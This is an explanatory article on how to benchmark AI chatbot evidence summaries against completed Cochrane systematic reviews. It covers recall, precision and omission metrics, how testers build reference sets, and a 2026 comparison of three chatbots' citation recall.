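# Benchmarking AI evidence summaries against completed systematic reviews

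## What a completed systematic review records, and why omissions are hard to see without one

A systematic review answers a defined question by searching for all the research that meets stated rules and combining the findings. Health organisations rely on these reviews when they write treatment guidelines, and regulators use them when licensing drugs. People now put the same questions to AI systems, including chatbots and research agents, which search, read and write a cited report over many steps. These systems answer in minutes and provide references. Benchmarking an AI answer against a completed review means giving the system the reviewers' question, then comparing its answer with the studies they included and the conclusions they reached. The main purpose is to find what the answer left out.

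Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and three found a benefit while seven found none. An AI system writes a summary that cites only the three, reports the size and result of each correctly, and links to the real papers. A reader who follows every link will find no mistakes but will still come away with the wrong idea of the drug. The same reader would have caught a made-up reference by looking it up, but checking the references can't reveal the seven missing trials. To find those, the reader would have to search the literature, which is the job the AI system was supposed to do.

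People cited evidence selectively long before chatbots did. The epidemiologist Paul Knipschild described how Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, quoted selectively from the medical literature to support his theory that vitamin C helps people live longer and feel better. When Knipschild and his colleagues searched systematically, they found one or two trials that strongly favoured vitamin C and a larger number that showed no benefit.

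Sterne, Egger and Davey Smith (2001), in *Investigating and dealing with publication and other biases in meta-analysis*, point out that studies with a significant treatment effect are more likely to be published, to appear in English, to be cited and to produce several papers each. Anyone who gathers the most visible papers will therefore tend to gather favourable ones, even without intending to. Leaving out half the trials at random, by contrast, would make the answer less certain but would not bias it in either direction. Sterne and colleagues were writing about human reviewers, so whether AI systems have the same bias has to be tested.

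### Accuracy and completeness

*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) offers reporting guidelines for health economists who use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It distinguishes accuracy, which is whether the specific elements of an output are correct, from comprehensiveness, which is whether the output includes everything relevant. It gives the example of a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies) that describes each of its studies accurately but is incomplete because it omits a pivotal trial. Fabricated references fall under a separate category, factuality, which covers whether claims and citations are true and verifiable.

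Fleurence and colleagues list recall among the measures of accuracy, which can be confusing because recall measures completeness when applied to a list of studies. They also rate the assessment of comprehensiveness as a mature field, on the grounds that experts and guidelines have well-established expectations, even though assessors usually judge it qualitatively. That rating looks generous if the goal is a quantitative measure. An expert who feels that a summary is missing nothing is relying on memory, which may favour the same famous trials as the summary. Fleurence and colleagues recommend comparing outputs with authoritative references, and a completed systematic review is about the most detailed such reference available.

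### How reviewers make a Cochrane review

Most of the detail in this section comes from Cochrane, a non-profit network of researchers, health professionals and patients that began in 1993 and publishes its reviews in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) explain in the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook for reviewers that most of these reviews assess the effects of a health or social care intervention. They draw mainly on randomized trials, in which chance determines who receives the treatment. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its plan.

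A systematic review starts with a question, which reviewers usually break into a population, an intervention, a comparison and outcomes. For a well-known Cochrane review, these might be women at risk of giving birth prematurely, corticosteroids, a placebo or no treatment, and the baby's survival. Reviewers then use the question to set eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies to include. In *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) name setting these rules in advance as one of the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative review, in which authors discuss the studies they choose.

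Reviewers then publish the plan as a protocol because, according to *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), people who already know the evidence may let it shape the question, the criteria or the choice of outcomes. For a similar reason, at least two people should independently select the studies, extract the data and rate the evidence, so Cochrane will not publish a review by a single person. The search has to cover as many eligible studies as possible, in any language, published or not.

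A search this broad returns many irrelevant records, so reviewers screen them. They read titles and abstracts first, discard the clearly irrelevant ones and obtain the full texts of the rest. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study meets the criteria, and the team must agree beforehand how it will resolve disagreements. A second reader is desirable but optional for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Reviewers may not exclude a trial merely because its results were reported in an unusable form, so the list of included studies can contain trials that contribute nothing to the pooled figures.

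Counting what a review includes is also complicated because a large trial may produce several papers, such as one on its main results, another on side effects and a third on a ten-year follow-up. Li, Higgins and Deeks, in *Collecting data*, make the study rather than the report the unit of interest, so reviewers link the papers and count the trial once. An AI system that cites three papers may therefore have found only one trial.

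From each study the reviewers extract the design, the participants, the treatments and the results, and they judge how far flaws in its conduct may have biased those results. Where the studies are similar enough, they combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger and more precise trials usually count for more. Finally they grade the certainty of the evidence, that is, how far readers can trust each estimated effect. The grading system, GRADE, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five things that reviewers weigh:

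- flaws in the design or conduct of the studies (risk of bias);
- results that disagree from study to study (inconsistency);
- participants, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question (indirectness);
- too little data for a firm estimate (imprecision);
- signs that unfavourable studies never reached print (publication bias).

### What the reviewers publish

A tester could use little of this unless the reviewers published it. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a Cochrane review should make public, and much of that information can be used to test an AI answer.

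| Part of the review | What it contains | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Included studies | Citations of the studies that met the eligibility criteria | Which studies the AI answer left out |
| Characteristics of included studies | Design, sample size, participants, interventions, outcomes measured, funding | Whether the missing studies share a feature, such as small size |
| Characteristics of excluded studies | Studies that a reader might expect to see, each with a reason for exclusion | Whether the answer relies on a study that the reviewers rejected |
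| Ongoing studies and studies awaiting classification | Eligible trials without results yet, and completed trials not yet incorporated | Whether a trial outside the list was known to the reviewers |
| Search methods | Sources, exact search terms, date of the last search | Whether a trial appeared too late for the review |
| Summary-of-findings table | Usually up to seven outcomes, with numbers of studies and participants, effects and certainty | Which outcomes the answer skipped, and whether it overstated their certainty |
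| Authors' conclusions | Implications for practice and for research | Whether the answer reaches the same conclusions |

Reviewers are supposed to list the main outcomes in the summary-of-findings table whether or not any study measured them, and these outcomes should normally include at least one benefit and one harm. A tester can therefore use the table to catch an AI answer that reports the benefit but omits the harm, or one that fails to mention that nobody has measured an outcome patients care about. Reviewers may also use wording to indicate certainty, reserving "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low-certainty evidence, and they should explain this convention if they use it. An AI answer that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" omits the uncertainty, even though it names the right outcome.

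In the list of excluded studies, Cumpston and colleagues explain, reviewers need not include every study they rejected after reading the full text, only those that readers would most likely have thought eligible. So when an AI system cites a trial that appears nowhere in the review, the published lists do not show whether the reviewers rejected it or never saw it. When reviewers do give reasons for exclusion, these are often about scope. Cochrane EPOC's *Which studies should be included in the characteristics of excluded studies table* gives sample wordings for excluding a trial from a high-income country from a review limited to poorer ones, and for excluding a trial whose control group also received the intervention. The first trial could still be excellent, and sensible to cite in answer to a slightly broader question.

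Other systematic reviews often record less. Cumpston and colleagues cite a survey by Nguyen and colleagues of 300 reviews indexed in databases in November 2020. At least a fifth gave no information about the years their search covered, and fewer than half provided a protocol or registration record. Cochrane reviews made up 3% of the sample but reported their methods more fully than the rest. Cochrane also lets users download the citations of included and excluded studies, along with search results and study data, so a tester doesn't have to copy them by hand.

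### Recall, precision and the omission rate

A tester can score an AI answer by comparing it with a review's list of included studies, called the reference set. Recall, which medical papers often call "sensitivity", is the share of the reference set that the AI system found or cited. The omission rate is the share that it missed. Precision is the share of what the system found or cited that belongs to the reference set.

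Suppose a review includes 20 trials and an AI answer cites 12, of which 9 are among the 20. The answer's recall is 45% (9 of 20), its omission rate is 55%, and its precision is 75% (9 of 12). If the answer instead cited only 3 trials, all of them in the review, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would fall to 15%. This second answer is another example of an accurate but incomplete summary, and anyone who checked only its references would find no fault with it.

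By contrast, reviewers who want as complete a set of studies as possible accept many irrelevant records, because searches with higher recall tend to have lower precision, as Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) note in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*. They mention one widely used search strategy for randomized trials with a precision of 7.8%, or about 13 records retrieved for every relevant one. That is tolerable when a trained team screens the results. The reader of an AI summary has no such team and would be annoyed to find that 12 of 13 references were irrelevant, so AI systems that write for such readers have a reason to keep their lists short.

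### Relative recall

The idea of using finished reviews as the standard comes from medical librarians. They build search filters, fixed sets of search terms that narrow a database search to one type of study, such as randomized trials. To measure a filter's recall, they need to know how many relevant records the database holds, which they can't learn from the filter itself. For years the usual solution was hand searching, in which people went through journals issue by issue and noted every relevant article. Sampson and colleagues cite a finding that hand searching yields the least per hour of the common ways to identify studies for a review.

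The studies included in a completed review come from several databases, reference lists and letters to experts, so a librarian can ask what share of them a single search filter would have retrieved. That share is the filter's relative recall. It is relative because the standard is what all the search methods found together, which may be less than what exists. Vincent and colleagues tested filters this way in 2003 against 16 reviews on deep vein thrombosis, and Doust and colleagues did so in 2005 against two reviews in different fields. Sampson and colleagues then tried it on a larger scale, with 105 Cochrane reviews, to see whether it could work as a general method.

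The 105 reviews included 2,014 trials. A librarian looked up each one in MEDLINE, a large database of medical journal articles, and found 1,456 of them, or 72%. The team then ran three versions of a standard filter for randomized trials. The broadest retrieved 98% of those 1,456 trials, a narrower one 94% and the narrowest 91%. A broader filter should miss fewer trials, so this order is what one would expect if the method works. The percentages depend heavily on the denominator. No filter could have found the trials absent from MEDLINE, but counting them as misses would lower the broadest filter's result from 98% to about 70%. Tests of AI systems also require a decision about whether to count trials that a system had no means of reaching as misses.

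Results also varied among the reviews behind these averages. The broadest filter missed nothing in 86 of the 105 reviews but missed ten trials in one, and the narrowest filter missed 23 trials in a single review. Sampson and colleagues recommend pooling many reviews partly because one review's search may have been poor. They mainly caution that relative recall depends on the quality of the original searches. If every search missed the same trials, a filter could score well while finding almost none of the existing trials.

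Librarians still use the technique. *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* uses a standard of 1,103 trials from 47 evidence reports that SBU, a Swedish health technology assessment agency, published between 2019 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a presentation based on a review for a US government health agency, concludes that evaluators can test automated search methods only retrospectively, against known included studies.

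An AI summary is harder to test than a search filter. A filter passes its records to people who screen them, so its recall measures only the search. An AI system searches, selects and writes before a reader sees its answer, so a trial missing from the answer may have been lost at any of those steps.

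## Building the test and counting what is missing

To benchmark an AI system against completed reviews, a tester chooses the reviews, turns each into a question, lists the studies that count, runs the system several times, matches each reference to its study, and counts the missing studies. Most of this work is clerical, but nearly every step involves a choice that changes the score, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tester made those choices.

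### Choosing the reviews

The simplest way to choose reviews is to take all of them from a given period. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested three chatbots on the 20 eligible reviews from two consecutive issues of the Cochrane database, leaving out protocols and reviews of diagnosis or prognosis. A tester who takes whole issues can't favour topics on which a system does well. Very recent reviews are also less likely to be in a chatbot's training data.

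The tester then has to accept reviews of whatever size turn up. *Exploring Treatment by Covariate Interactions Using Subgroup Analysis and Meta-Regression* examined 52 Cochrane reviews from 2012 and 2013, and 21 of them had no trials or only one, apparently counting only trials that reported the outcome under study. Recall is undefined for a review with no trials and can only be 0% or 100% for a review with one. By contrast, the 26 Cochrane reviews on hypertension in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* had a median of 16 trials, and a quarter had more than 50. Small reviews tend to raise average recall because even a short answer can cover them completely. A tester can set a minimum size, such as five included studies, but this removes questions with little research.

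Dropping reviews after seeing the results is harder to defend. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested a method for having a language model write PubMed searches, using the studies included in 81 reviews as the standard. Average recall was 62%, but few reviews were near that average. 35 of the searches found every study and 18 found none. Excluding searches with recall below 20% raised the average to 80%. The higher average applies only to questions where the method didn't fail badly, and a user can't know beforehand which ones those are.

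Testers should also develop a prompt on one set of reviews and test it on another. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that its search found 145 of 146 eligible studies the reviewers already knew about. However, the reviewers had chosen their search terms with the help of studies they knew they had missed, so they do not treat the 145 as an independent estimate of recall. Similarly, if someone rewrote a prompt until a chatbot found every trial in five reviews, the score on those five would be weak evidence of how well the chatbot would do on a sixth.

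### Turning a review into a question

A Cochrane review offers several ready-made questions. The title usually gives the treatment and the condition. The objective is normally a single sentence. According to Cumpston and colleagues, it should say that the review assesses the effects of an intervention for a health problem in a certain type of people. A tester can also use the plain language summary to get a version that a patient might ask. None of these contains the full eligibility criteria. An objective typically leaves out the study designs, the minimum length of follow-up and the details of what the control group received.

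A question that leaves out some of the review's criteria is broader than the review, which can lower both recall and precision. Suppose 60 trials are relevant to the question as worded, but only 12 meet the review's criteria. An answer that cites 10 of the 60, without favouring any kind of trial, will include about 2 of the 12. Its recall is then about 17% and its precision about 20%, even though every trial it cites is relevant to the question the system received. If the question had included all the criteria, an answer citing 10 relevant trials would have had a recall of 83% and a precision of 100%. Ineligible trials lower precision directly, and they lower recall by taking up places in an answer of limited length.

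Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were broader than the Cochrane reviews' criteria. Among the trials that chatbots cited but Cochrane reviewers had rejected, the most common reasons for rejection were the study design, intervention, comparator and population. A patient who asked whether weight-loss medicines help people with high blood pressure might be glad to hear about an observational study that a review of randomized trials had to exclude.

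A question can also be too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues advise reviewers to use outcomes as eligibility criteria only rarely, so a review may include trials that didn't measure the outcome in the tester's question. If the tester asks whether a drug prevents deaths, a good answer may leave out included trials that measured only blood pressure, and the tester will count them as omissions. Cochrane reviews present each study's results by outcome, so the tester can avoid this by scoring the answer only against trials with data on deaths, or by asking about the treatment's effects in general.

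The wording of a question affects recall even when its scope stays the same. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each question that differed only in whether the opening presented the user as a patient, a clinician or a researcher who compiles evidence. Average recall was 36.1% for the patient, 38.6% for the clinician and 42.8% for the researcher. The researcher also received longer lists of studies, which may account for some of the difference. In *Chained Prompting*, a new prompt for extracting the population, intervention, comparison and outcome from each review raised average recall from 62% to 87% on the same 81 reviews, and the number of searches that found nothing fell from 18 to 3. This effect is much larger, but a database search can fail completely because of one badly chosen term. Thomas, in *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools*,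 describes searches by AI agents as less vulnerable to this problem.

Asking for a list of studies probably also raises recall. Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for one, and they suggest this is one reason their chatbots did better than those in earlier tests. They also told the chatbots to use only primary studies, which they doubt ordinary users would do. Testers should ask for every eligible study if they want to know how much the system can find, but they should leave such instructions out and expect lower recall if they are interested in what patients actually read.

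### Fixing the reference set and the cut-off date

The reference set is normally the complete list of included studies, but testers often shorten it. They may keep only the studies that have a DOI (a permanent identifier for an online document), or only those in PubMed, because software can match these automatically. *Chained Prompting* scored its searches against the PubMed identifiers of included studies. Studies without an identifier are often old, unpublished or available only as conference abstracts, and are probably hard for an AI system to find, so removing them tends to raise recall. The same issue arose with search filters and trials absent from MEDLINE.

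Limiting the test to articles with accessible full texts can shrink the standard much further. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested language models on the screening and data extraction behind reviews of dangerous pathogens. It used only open-access articles that its software could download and match to the reviewers' labels, which came to 16,248 of 60,233 records, or 27%. The share ranged from 17% for one pathogen to about half for another. To check whether this restriction distorted the results, the researchers obtained 1,004 closed-access articles by hand and found broadly similar performance in a matched comparison. This suggests that models handle closed-access articles about as well as open-access ones once they have the text, but it doesn't show that a chatbot searching the web would find them as easily. Testers who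 shorten the list should report recall against both the short and the full version.

The fairest way to treat trials that appeared after the cut-off date, when the reviewers stopped searching, is to leave them out of both recall and precision. Cochrane's *Reporting search dates* requires reviewers to search all relevant databases within the 12 months before publication, so even a new review can be a year behind. If reviewers repeat the search shortly before publication but don't have time to assess everything, they place the new trials under "studies awaiting classification", and the official search date stays the same. Citing a trial from after the cut-off is not an error, and counting it as one lowers precision. The penalty grows with the age of the review because an AI system with web access will find more trials that the reviewers couldn't have seen.

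When reviewers searched different databases on different dates, Cochrane tells them to record the earliest as the official date. A review dated March may therefore include a trial that appeared in May. Using the date as a strict cutoff would remove that trial from the reference set, so it is safer to keep every included study and use the date only to sort studies the review doesn't list.

### Running the system several times

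A chatbot can give different references each time it receives the same question. Liu and colleagues ran every prompt four times, each in a new session. To measure the overlap between two answers, they divided the number of included studies that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average was between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the chatbot. At the lower end, only a little over half of the included studies across two answers appeared in both, on average.

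Repeated runs show whether the results are consistent, but Thomas also recommends checking robustness, meaning whether a small change to the input greatly changes the output. This requires several wordings of the same question, because four runs of one prompt can agree closely and still all miss a trial that a slightly different wording would have found. The tester should decide in advance how to combine the runs, since reporting only the best one would raise the score and describe an answer that most users never see.

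### From references to studies

The tester next has to work out which study each reference belongs to. *Involvement of African patient populations in clinical trials on leprosy*, for example, found 22 reports of 18 trials. Matching reports to trials can be difficult, because Li and colleagues warn that two papers on the same trial may not cite each other, share an author or agree on the results. They suggest comparing registration numbers, sponsors, locations, doses, numbers of participants and dates. A single paper may also describe more than one trial, and its reference then counts for each of them.

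The tester also has to decide which faulty references to accept. Liu and colleagues accepted any reference that let them identify the study, such as a trial name, an author and year, or a working link. They allowed a wrong volume number if the other details clearly identified one study, but gave no credit for a reference they couldn't trace. They used AI to propose matches, and one of them then checked every match by hand. Rejecting all faulty references would have lowered the scores unevenly, because the error rate was 5.9% for one chatbot and 0.2% for another.

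References to other reviews are harder to count. Suppose an answer cites a single meta-analysis that covers all 12 trials in the reference set. If the tester counts only direct citations, recall is zero, although the reader may learn what all 12 trials found. Crediting every trial in the meta-analysis raises recall to 100%, although the system may have found just one paper. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for primary studies only. A tester who allows other reviews would do best to report the trials found through them separately.

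### Scoring one answer

In an invented example, a review includes 12 trials, described in 17 reports. An AI answer has 9 references. Six are reports of 5 included trials, one is a report of a trial that the reviewers excluded, and two are reports of separate trials that the review doesn't list anywhere. The answer therefore cites 8 trials, 5 of which the review included.

Let *n* be the number of studies in the reference set, *c* the number the answer cites, and *h* the number in both. Recall is *h* / *n* and precision is *h* / *c*. Here *n* is 12, *c* is 8 and *h* is 5, but other ways of counting give quite different figures for the same answer.

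| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by study | 5 of 12 included trials | 42% |
| Recall by report | 6 of 17 reports | 35% |
| Recall if only 10 of the trials have a DOI, including the 5 cited | 5 of 10 trials | 50% |
| Precision by study | 5 of 8 cited trials | 63% |
| Precision by reference | 6 of 9 references | 67% |
| Precision without the 2 unlisted trials | 5 of 6 cited trials | 83% |

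Recall by report is the least useful of these. An answer that cited the main paper of every included trial would score only 12 of 17, or 71%. Follow-up papers can matter, for example when they contain the only data on long-term harms, but a tester who cares about those harms should check the answer for them directly.

Precision depends mostly on how the tester treats the unlisted trials. It is 63% if they are counted as wrong and 83% if they are ignored. Neither figure is reliable until someone reads the two trials, which might be irrelevant, too recent for the review, or eligible but overlooked by the reviewers. On average, about a quarter of the studies that Liu and colleagues' chatbots cited were in neither the included nor the excluded list.

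### The effect of answer length

If an answer cites four studies and the review includes twenty, recall is at most 20%, even if all four belong to the review. More generally, when an answer cites *c* studies and the review includes a larger number, *n*, recall can't exceed *c* / *n*.

This ceiling matters in practice. The reviews Liu and colleagues used included 442 studies in total, or about 22 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited an average of 3.9 studies per answer, and GPT-5.5 cited 15.8. Similar proportions of the cited studies were in the reviews (69% for Gemini and 65% for GPT-5.5), but average recall was 17% for Gemini and 63% for GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in recall largely to the number of studies cited, and these figures support that.

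*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, corrects its scores for length when a query has more relevant documents than the system may return. In its example, a query has 500 relevant documents and the system may return only 100, so a perfect system would score 20%. *BEIR* divides by the limit instead of the number of relevant documents whenever the limit is smaller, so the perfect system scores 100%.

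This correction works in *BEIR* because the testers set the limit. A chatbot can cite any number of studies. If the tester used that number as the limit, the four-study answer would score 4 of 4, which is the same as its precision. The tester therefore has to fix the number in the question, for example by asking for the ten most important trials. In the invented review, an answer that found 5 of the 12 trials would then score 5 of 10.

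Even then, the correction shows only how well the system used a limited space. The reader of a four-study answer still hasn't heard of the other sixteen studies. Length also matters in itself, since an answer may be short because the system kept it brief or because its search found little. Asking the same system for a complete list helps to tell these apart, because a system that was only being brief should be able to list more studies.

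### Combining reviews and runs

Suppose a second review includes only 3 trials and the AI system finds all of them. Recall is now 42% for one review and 100% for the other. The average over reviews is 71%. Pooling all the studies instead gives 8 of 15, or 53%. In symbols, with *m* reviews:

- average over reviews = (*h*₁/*n*₁ + *h*₂/*n*₂ + … + *h*ₘ/*n*ₘ) / *m*
- pooled recall = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

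Averaging recall across questions gives each question the same weight, which suits a user who wants to know how well the system will do on the next question. Pooled recall weights every study equally, so one review with 100 trials can outweigh twenty small ones. It will usually be lower than the average because short answers miss a larger share of the studies in large reviews.

Neither figure shows how the results vary. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* instead reports a median recall of 36%, with the middle half of reviews spanning 33 percentage points. *BibliZap*, an evaluation of a tool that follows citations from one paper to another, also gives the proportion of reviews in which recall reached 80%, 90% or 100%. These thresholds are useful to people who need a nearly complete list. In *Chained Prompting*, 35 of 81 searches found everything and 18 found nothing,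 which is more informative than the average recall of 62%.

Repeated runs raise a similar choice. Suppose a second run on the 12-trial review also finds 5 trials, 3 of which the first run had found. Recall for a single run is 42% on average. The union of the two runs, meaning every trial that either of them cited, contains 7 of the 12 trials, so its recall is 58%. For *K* runs on one review, where *hₖ* is the number of included studies that run *k* cites:

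- single-run recall = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *hₖ*) / (*K* × *n*), summing over all *K* runs
- union recall = number of included studies cited in at least one run / *n*

Another run cannot lower union recall, but it often lowers precision because unwanted studies accumulate too. If each run also cited 3 trials from outside the review, and none of these appeared in both runs, the union would contain 13 trials and have a precision of 54%, compared with 63% for each run alone. Single-run recall is the right figure for someone who asks once, while union recall is relevant to a team that plans to run the system repeatedly and screen everything it finds.

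Liu and colleagues report that a single answer contained 39.2% of the included studies on average. When they combined the 36 answers for each review, from three chatbots and three kinds of user, the answers contained 74.2% of all 442 studies. The 35-point gap reflects both the benefit of asking again and the change from averaging over answers to pooling over studies, so it is not an estimate of the gain from repeating a question to one chatbot.

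### How much uncertainty to report

A test on 20 reviews with 22 studies each provides far fewer than 440 independent observations, because studies from the same review tend to be found or missed together. If a system misunderstands a review's question or searches for the wrong drug name, it may miss all 22 studies. A confidence interval that treats the studies as independent will therefore be too narrow.

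Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the average number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. If ρ is 0.2 and there are 22 studies per review, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5.2, so the 440 studies carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. If pooled recall was 50%, the 95% interval would be about ±11 percentage points rather than ±5.

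In a real test ρ is unknown, so the tester estimates the clustering from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that adds a clustering term to the ordinary squared standard error. To calculate this term, the tester takes every pair of results from the same group, multiplies their differences from the overall mean, sums the products, and divides by the square of the total number of results. If studies from the same review tend to be found or missed together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A tester who averages over reviews can use a simpler method, calculating one recall figure per review and then the standard error of those figures.

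Clustering studies by review can change a conclusion. Liu and colleagues examined whether chatbots were more likely to cite studies that other papers cite often. The p-value was 0.010 when they treated every study as independent and 0.057, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, when they clustered by review.

More runs per review don't make up for having few reviews. Let *V* be the variance of true recall between reviews and *W* the variance between runs on the same review. Miller's analysis gives the variance of average recall as (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *m*, where *m* is the number of reviews and *K* is the number of runs on each, so extra runs reduce only the part due to *W*. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 percentage points between reviews and 10 between runs. With 20 reviews and one run each, the standard error is 6.0 points. Four runs each reduce it only to 5.7, while 40 reviews with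 one run each reduce it to 4.3 with half as many runs in total. Liu and colleagues' 720 answers also cover only 20 reviews.

Even the clustered methods may give intervals that are too narrow with so few reviews. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the usual intervals, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, were too narrow with or without an adjustment for clustering. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the adjustment needs about 50 groups. Liu and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 20 reviews, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests with independent questions. Their simulations used answers that were either right or wrong, so intervals for recall may be too narrow by a larger or smaller amount. Bayesian intervals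 performed better in the simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them for clustered data.

Small reviews produce the most misleading intervals. For the invented review where the system found all three trials, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if recall were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple proportions, runs from 44% to 100%, but it still assumes the three trials are independent.

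Comparing two systems or two prompts is easier than estimating either one's recall, provided that both are tested on the same reviews. The tester subtracts one score from the other within each review, which removes much of the variation due to differences in review difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' test, recall had a standard deviation of about 30 points across answers, but the 6.8-point gap between the researcher's and the patient's versions of the questions had an interval of only 4.6 to 9.1 points.

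## What chatbots cite when asked a question that a Cochrane review has answered

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues put the questions behind 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies the review included, and almost all its references were to real papers.

The reviews came from Issues 6 and 7 of 2026. Seven were about drugs or biological treatments, and the others covered subjects such as surgery, nutritional supplements, physical therapy and telehealth. Each chatbot answered every question 12 times, four times for each kind of user (patient, clinician and researcher).

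All three chatbots could search the web. Their training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026, before the reviews appeared, so they couldn't have memorised the finished reviews, although the data may have included earlier versions. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary chat setting because they wanted to know how chatbots handle everyday questions. They did not test ChatGPT's and Gemini's research agents, which might have found more.

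| Result | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies cited per answer | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Share of cited studies that the review included | 64.6% | 52.3% | 69.0% |
| Average recall | 63.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Standard deviation of recall, in percentage points | 29.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
| Overlap between repeated answers (1 = same included studies) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
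| Included studies cited at least once in 240 answers | 303 of 442 | 236 of 442 | 119 of 442 |
| Citations with wrong details, such as the year | 1.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Citations that match no real publication | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Answers that mention a Cochrane review | 0 | 66 | 0 |

Even GPT-5.5's answers were unpredictable. An answer that cited only a third of the review's included studies would be just one standard deviation below its average, and the user could not tell that it was one of the poorer answers.

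### Why recall differed so much between chatbots

List length, which Liu and colleagues consider the main cause, explains Gemini's low recall well. Its lists were about a quarter as long as GPT-5.5's, and its recall was a little over a quarter as high. The prompt told the chatbots to find primary studies and list them at the end but didn't ask for every eligible study, so an answer that listed only four studies followed the instructions.

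List length explains less of Claude's lower recall. Claude cited 78% as many studies as GPT-5.5, but its recall was 59% as high. The rest of the gap comes from which studies it cited. Nearly half of Claude's studies were outside the review's included list, compared with about a third of GPT-5.5's. Some of those Claude cited from outside the list may have been good answers to the question as worded, since the prompts were broader than the reviews' criteria, but all three chatbots had the same prompts.

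The models also ran on different settings, with GPT-5.5 on high reasoning, Claude on medium effort and Gemini on extended thinking, so Claude might have done better on a higher setting. General ability doesn't seem to explain the differences in their results. The three models scored between 41% and 44% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts in many subjects, and GPT-5.5 scored lowest. None of the companies discloses how its chatbot searches for and ranks papers, so Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from the training data, the search or the reasoning.

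### Asking again, or asking another chatbot

An average GPT-5.5 answer contained roughly 10 included studies, estimated by multiplying the average length of its lists by the average share of included studies. All 12 of its answers to a question together contained about 15, while the average review had 22. By the same calculation, the number rose from roughly 6 to 12 for Claude and from 3 to 6 for Gemini. Repeating the question therefore increased the count proportionally more for the weaker chatbots, as expected from the lower overlap between their answers. But 12 answers from Gemini still contained fewer included studies than a typical single answer from GPT-5.5.

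Adding a second chatbot turned up few new studies. GPT-5.5 cited 303 of the 442 included studies at least once, Claude cited another 24, and Gemini cited only one that neither of the others had. Together, in 36 answers to every question, they cited 328 studies (74.2%) and never cited the other 114. Only 107 studies appeared in answers from all three chatbots, so two people who use different chatbots can easily get quite different evidence.

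*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found that each tool returned relevant papers that the others missed. PubMed, the free database of medical literature, returned 31 relevant papers that no chat tool found, the most of any tool. Claude returned 21 that the other tools missed, the most of any language model. This suggests that someone who wants to fill gaps in a chatbot's answer may gain more from searching a database than from asking another chatbot.

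The gap of 6.8 percentage points between researchers and patients arose mainly because researchers got longer lists, since the share of cited studies that belonged to the reviews was similar for all kinds of user. The gap was wider when repeated answers were combined, with 314 of the included studies appearing in the answers to researchers and 249 in the answers to patients. Forty-three studies appeared only when the user claimed to be a researcher, and four only when the user claimed to be a patient.

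Liu and colleagues point out that real patients express themselves in more varied and less structured ways than these prompts. Few patients would ask for primary studies, either. The 36.1% recall in the patient version may therefore overestimate recall in ordinary use.

### Which studies the chatbots missed

The 114 studies that never appeared were smaller, older and less often cited than the 328 that did. Their median sample size was 97 participants, compared with 195 for the others. Their median publication year was 2009, compared with 2014, and they had a median of 2.3 citations per year, compared with 5.5. Open access made less difference. Of the missed studies, 45% were free to read, compared with 56% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

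These features tend to be correlated, since large trials often attract more citations. Liu and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature relates to the odds of retrieval while holding the others fixed. They counted a study as retrieved if any of the 36 answers to the question cited it. Only sample size had a statistically significant effect. Each doubling raised the odds of retrieval by 50% (95% confidence interval 24% to 81%).

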